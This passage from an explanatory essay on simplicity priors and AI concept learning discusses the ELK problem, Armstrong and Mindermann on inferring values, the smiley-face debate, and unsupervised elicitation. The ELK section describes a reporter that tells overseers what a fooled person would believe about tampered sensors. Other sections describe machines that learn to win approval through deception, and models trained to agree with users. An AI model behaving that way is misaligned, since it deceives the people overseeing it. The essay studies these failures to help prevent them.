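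The theorem also takes the list of features as given, and someone could choose a list with "grue" on it. Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version that depends less on the list, for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features. Rotating the axes of the data then doesn't change which rules count as simple. For the families of rules they study, the number of examples this version needs grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

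They illustrated the idea with US census records from 2024. They trained models on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 data columns a model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people above and below the $50,000 threshold.

| Columns used, on average | New people in California | People in Texas |
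|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rises above 102, accuracy in California hardly changes while accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points, so a test in California alone would not have revealed the drop. The experiment doesn't check the theorem's condition, because Aaronson and colleagues measured how much each column changed by itself, not how the columns changed together. Categories found only in California also became columns of zeros for Texas, which may account for some of the drop.

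### Which concept trained networks adopt

Networks are flexible enough to represent most rival classifiers. In a 2017 experiment described by Sterkenburg and colleagues, researchers randomly labelled the pictures in a standard image set, and networks learned the labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures. So the range of classifiers a network can represent doesn't explain which one it learns, and the training method must favour some over others.

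That preference need not be for short programs. For linear models with at least as many features as examples, the standard training method, started with all weights at zero, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the features "smiling person" and "smile-shaped curve" always occur together in training. A weight of 1 on either feature alone would fit, but weights of 1/2 on both have a smaller sum of squares. On a molecular smiley face only the curve is present, so the score is 1/2, halfway between yes and no, and the model has learned neither concept.

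Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether code length predicts which feature a network will use. The network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using pictures from several invented environments. The digit's colour also helped to predict the label, though the relationship varied between environments. A watermark at the edge of the picture, whose patterns revealed the environment, helped to predict the label too.

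For each feature, they estimated

bits to learn the feature + N × bits per label once the network has learned it,

where N is the number of training examples. They found the first term by subtracting the code length under the final network from the prequential total, as in the simpler estimate of epiplexity. In an invented case, colour takes 100 bits to learn and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while the digit's shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. Colour gives the shorter total up to 4,750 examples, and shape does beyond that.

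Networks trained on datasets of different sizes switched features close to where the estimates predicted. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

When colour was the shortcut, larger datasets made the networks rely more on the digit's shape, but with watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. Larger datasets made it worthwhile to learn the watermark patterns, which can mislead the network in a new environment. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a network from learning such cues.

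This is good evidence that code length matters, though it comes from one artificial task with a few separable features. It also mostly concerns features that predict the label with different accuracy. If two classifiers fit every example equally well, both need the same number of bits per label, so the one that takes fewer bits to learn has the shorter total code length, however much data of the same kind is added.

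An older benchmark, HappyFaces, tests that case. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the word. A second, unlabelled set also includes pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The learner has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A learner that behaves mostly at random can score 75%. The best method at the benchmark's release scored 92.5% when the face and word conflicted in a tenth of the unlabelled pictures. Once a learner has both classifiers, a person can show which one was intended by labelling one picture of a smiling face marked "SAD".

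### Finding the disagreements and asking

The HappyFaces approach suggests a way to use relative complexity without relying on the odds alone.

1. List rivals. Look for properties that every training example shared, or that always went with one label, and write down the classifiers that depend on them. Training on data with every feature but one shuffled, as Marty and colleagues did, can produce more.
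2. Estimate how many bits each one adds to the background. Drop a rival only if it is behind by more than a change of reference machine could explain.
3. Run the remaining classifiers on unlabelled data from the new source. If that source doesn't yet contain the cases that cause concern, make some, for example by drawing smiley faces.
4. Answer where the classifiers agree. Where they disagree, abstain or ask for a label, starting with the input that divides the remaining weight most evenly.

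A single label on data of the new kind can rule out the rival concept, which no amount of further training data of the old kind could do. If someone labels the first molecular smiley face "no", that eliminates the rival, even if it is simpler than the intended concept.

How often to ask depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose the learner answers only when at least 99% of the remaining weight agrees, and otherwise asks. A mistake then removes at least 99% of the weight, and the answer to a question removes more than 1%. For a concept that adds 500 bits, the halving argument gives these limits:

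| Agreement needed to answer | Most mistakes | Most questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 |
| 90% | 150 | 3,289 |
| 99% | 75 | 34,483 |
| 99.9% | 50 | about 346,000 |

The learner can't reach both limits, because mistakes and questions use up the same 500 bits. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99.9% cuts the maximum number of mistakes by a factor of ten but may require hundreds of thousands of labels.

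These limits still assume that someone corrects the mistakes. A learner with a finite list of candidate concepts doesn't need corrections if it answers only when all the remaining candidates agree, and asks for the right answer when they disagree. If the intended concept is on the list, every answer the learner gives is right. Each reply to a question rules out at least one candidate, so with 1,000 candidates it asks at most 999 times. The method fails if the list contains all possible programs, because programs that fit the examples will disagree about any new input, and the learner would have to ask every time.

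The list of candidates therefore has to be short enough that they sometimes agree, and it has to include the intended concept. If nobody thought of smiley faces when writing the list, every candidate might accept them, and the learner would then accept them without asking.

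## When the unintended classifier is the simpler one

jacobt's rule gives the most trust to the classifier that adds the fewest bits to the background. If a rival adds fewer bits than the intended concept, the rule favours the rival, and so do the odds between them. In the invented example about smiles, a background of human records avoided this problem by making "person" and "happy" cheap to describe. But the same records also show what people say, believe and do, and this makes other rivals cheap.

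### Predicting the labeller

One such rival predicts what the labeller would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies it using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A program called the predictor uses the camera's view of the vault and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The vault's software searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

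A natural remedy is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers for simple cases in which they are confident, and hope that the reporter will also be right in cases they cannot follow. Two reporters fit their answers equally well:

- The direct translator looks up the diamond in the predictor's model of the vault and reports where it is.
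- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and reports that.

Here the reporter is the classifier, the predictor is the background, the direct translator is the intended concept, and the human simulator is its rival. The translator and the simulator disagree only when the video would deceive a person, which never happens in the simple cases.

Labelling mistakes favour the simulator, because it reproduces any mistake that follows from how people interpret the video, while the translator needs extra bits to record these mistakes. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, listing the wrong ones takes about 810 bits, so the translator must be at least that much shorter than the simulator to have the shorter total. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the problem worse, since with a million labels at the same error rate the translator must be about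 81,000 bits shorter.

### Which reporter is shorter

Even without labelling mistakes, the translator may not be shorter than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues represent both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The simulator, however, has to contain the person's whole network, a method for drawing conclusions from it, and a routine for extracting the video, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can check the points one by one until it finds the diamond. A translator for a single question could be shorter still, because it would need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the person's model.

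However, the translator's length depends on the size of the predictor, while the simulator's does not. If the predictor reasons about molecules or physical fields instead of solid objects, each additional layer between its variables and the human idea of a diamond may lengthen the translator. The table gives invented lengths in bits.

| What the predictor's variables describe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
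|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Molecules | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Fields | 300,000 | 100,000 |

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic and that the translation could not grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks.

A richer background can shorten both reporters. The estimate of 100,000 bits for the simulator is for a predictor that contains no model of people. A predictor trained on human records needs such a model to predict what people write and do, and the simulator could call that model with perhaps a few hundred bits. The translator also becomes shorter if the records lead the predictor to represent diamonds and theft much as people do. jacobt's large collection of human data would therefore shorten both reporters, but it could shorten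 the simulator more. This is a particular concern for language models because they are first trained to predict what a person would write.

### Other ways to penalise the simulator

A penalty on running time might favour the translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. The penalty fails if that reasoning is easy in all the training cases, because the simulator's running time is then fixed while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a dataset with harder problems would make the penalty work.

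Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. This would penalise a simulator, which works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, but not a translator, which fits only one. A translator might report a diamond whenever variables 38 and 187 are equal, a rule that would be meaningless with any other predictor. The penalty resembles rewarding the bits a reporter shares with the background. But a simulator can avoid it by comparing the predictor with a stored copy and answering nonsense if they differ. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copy takes few bits if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms. Under relative complexity the copy always takes few bits, because the predictor is already in the background.

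The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator can get this reward too, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead describe the labeller to the learner. They expect a pretrained model to correct some labelling mistakes by itself, if its background makes the intended concept simpler than a rule that reproduces the mistakes. They cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the errors, and did so better after unsupervised training related to the task. But if a labeller consistently rewards agreement with the user, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that fits the labels, and the model may learn it.

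Harris and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. Each prompt included a description of how suggestible the judge was. After training, they described a judge who was not suggestible at all, which never occurred in training. The model's rate of wrong agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. These are averages over nine runs, and in three of them the model still tended to agree.

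The learner still predicts the labeller here, but its makers can change which labeller it predicts if they know what is wrong with the labels and can describe it. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the method only partly undid the damage. Models trained on slanted articles scored 64.8% with descriptions of the slant and 49.8% without them, while the original model scored 82.0% before training on those articles.

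### Inferring values from behaviour

A learner could avoid labels altogether and infer what people value from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simplicity does not make this possible. They assume that the learner already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. It has to explain the policy with two parts:

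- a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person values;
- a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and represents how the person pursues those values, including any biases.

A pair fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the person's policy. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce that policy. The table shows five pairs for an invented person who wants to save money but keeps buying sweets at the till.

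| Pair | Planner | Reward | Buying the sweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Pursues the reward with human biases | Savings, health, pleasure and so on | Is often a mistake |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and does what the person does | Zero for every action | Has no value either way |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Is exactly what the person wants |
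| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Is what the person wants to avoid |
| Negated | Reverses the reward's sign, then plans like the reasonable planner | The reasonable reward with its sign reversed | Is good insofar as it harms savings and health |

All five produce the same behaviour, so observing the person further cannot tell them apart. A machine that maximised the negated reward would work against everything the person values.

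Armstrong and Mindermann show in two steps that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.

1. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy. Any pair that fits therefore contains the policy, and its complexity is at least K(policy) minus a constant.
2. A short program can build each of these three pairs from the policy. Their complexity is therefore at most K(policy) plus a constant.

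The negated pair differs from the reasonable pair by two sign changes, so their complexities are also nearly equal. The constants are small in any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number in a list.

If the policy is the background, the three degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair adds much more, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reasonable pair also depends on whose judgement counts as reasonable. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people have changed their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Nobody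 has found a short program that leads from the policy to the reasonable pair, though none of this proves that no such program exists.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot get from observing behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose better options and that their errors are random. This is too strong, because many human errors are systematic. The two authors hope that weaker assumptions will be enough, and note that people must already share some, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

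jacobt's background contains more than behaviour. It includes texts in which people explain each other's actions, and these could make the reasonable pair much cheaper. But the degenerate pairs would still add only a few instructions, so the reasonable pair could not gain much of a lead over them. Labels would help more. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair every action is one. A single action labelled "mistake" and another labelled "sensible" therefore rule out all three. Deciding to trust those labels is a normative assumption, though, and a learner that relies on them may again learn to predict what people call a mistake.

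### Considerations absent from the labels

Another kind of rival classifier leaves out considerations that never affected a training label, as in Yudkowsky's life-support example, which he took from the case of Terri Schiavo. A classifier that includes them needs a rule for the old cases and something more for the new ones. Unless the addition takes few bits to specify given the background knowledge, a preference for short programs favours the classifier without it.

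Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because they do not notice how much goes into their own concepts. Whether a molecular smiley face is a smile depends on what the concept is for, even though it seems obvious that it is not one. Someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. In Hibbard's plan, "smile" has to specify what a powerful machine should produce, so the concept's boundary depends on much of what Hibbard values.

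jacobt's reply, that complex values can still be simple relative to data about people, is plausible for the Schiavo case today, because people have since written at length about it. It may also hold for a new case if the answer follows from what people have already written, but not if someone still has to make a choice.

In an exchange with the AI researcher Shane Legg, Yudkowsky came close to accepting jacobt's point. He wrote that a machine could get most of the information it needs about morality by studying people, and that the step from predicting their moral reasoning to an idealised version of it might be short. But he thought a machine with other goals would never take that step. To achieve its goals, it needs to know what people can be brought to approve of, including through bribery and deception. Knowing what they would approve of if they had all the facts wouldn't help it predict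 them, because that has no effect on their behaviour. Both concepts may be simple relative to the machine's model of people, but "what people will approve of" is probably simpler, because the other also requires the idealisation.

### The debate since 2022

In October 2022, contributors to LessWrong argued about whether modern machine learning had refuted the 2008 post. A critic said that the forum's early writers had not expected a machine to learn an accurate model of human values before it became dangerous. A defender replied that everyone had expected an advanced machine to know what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care, a point a member of Yudkowsky's institute had made in 2013.

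The critic answered that Hibbard's plan was an attempt to make a machine care, so it mattered a great deal whether his happiness recogniser learned the right concept. Another participant quoted the 2008 post, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories, such as "good", that no set of training examples fully determines. If a machine can learn these boundaries from examples, the problem is easier than he thought.

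The defender conceded that the emphasis may have changed between 2008 and 2013, and that the systems of 2022 had surprised most people with their grasp of vague human concepts. But he doubted that a machine would understand goodness well enough while its makers could still change its goals.

The argument resumed in 2024 in the comments on the original post. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea that a simple word could do so much by comparing it to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. A commenter pointed out that neural networks now play chess well after similar training. A critic then concluded that the "simple little words" do work, and that Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts had made him too pessimistic about what networks learn. The critic had also asked a language model about molecular smiley faces, and it had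 not mistaken them for what people want.

An opponent replied that developers train such models to give answers that people rate highly, so one could expect a good answer whatever the model's goals were. Others objected that this assumes the model pursues high ratings, which is in dispute. One added that a model must have learned what makes people smile to produce answers they like.

The model's answer is good evidence that the intended concept takes few bits to specify given what the model has learned, since a short question was enough to elicit it. But people had discussed molecular smiley faces online for well over a decade, so the example was probably not new to the model. The answer also doesn't show which concept a system would adopt if engineers trained it on labelled smiles and then had it produce as many smiles as possible.

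The 2008 post also supports the defenders. Yudkowsky wrote that even if a machine learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles, a superintelligent one would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Its goal would be wrong even though its classifier was right. jacobt's measure applies to the classifier, so it bears more on the dispute about learning concepts than on the dispute about caring.

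### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested how much a pretrained model can do with little more than the simple words. The model gets a question such as whether one answer is "more helpful and harmless" than another, and a set of examples without labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, searches for the labels that maximise

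α × (sum of log P(label | its input and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow a single concept the model already has. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it.

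The table compares the accuracy of models that learned from these labels with that of models that learned from labels people supplied.

| Task | Labels from the search | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
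| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People scored only 60% on the last task, so the method brought out an ability that human labellers could not have taught. The second task is also encouraging, because a classifier that predicts popular belief would label common misconceptions as true. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the benchmark answers were in the training data of the models in the table. They also used the method to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with data the pretrained model had not seen. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

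Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect this success to description length. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability, which the model computes by predicting each label from the earlier ones. Maximising coherence therefore minimises the prequential code length, with the pretrained model as background. (The search by Wen and colleagues uses a related score, but predicts each label from all the others.) They also prove that, among methods that penalise description length, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the probabilities closest to those that generate the data. They expect a pretrained model to come closest in practice. The theory assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models.

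The method is thus close to jacobt's step 4 without any examples of the intended concept, and the simplest labelling may not be the intended one. One way to make labels predictable is to give every item the same label. The learner in the earlier example that only counts labels would need about 10 bits for 1,000 identical labels, while 1,000 varied labels that a model predicts with 90% confidence take about 152. The penalty for contradictions excludes this solution, because two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. Without the penalty, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on the helpfulness task, but rarely on the misconceptions task.

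Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected the method to fail. They supposed that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The question gave the model no information about the rule, though a few labelled pairs might have been enough to identify it. Complexity was not the obstacle, since "contains the word sun" has a very short description given any language model.

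In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on harder datasets. One of these methods uses less compute than that of Wen and colleagues and produces labels that are about as accurate. In one dataset, each political statement was true or false and also leaned left or right. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted about accuracy. In another, the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Adding this statement made the methods less accurate at finding the correct solution.

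Other tests used training sets in which nearly all examples had the same correct label, or that mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method reliably did well on any of these challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried training several unsupervised classifiers, in the hope that one would track the truth, and combining unsupervised training with correct labels from an easier task. Both approaches sometimes improved results, but not reliably.
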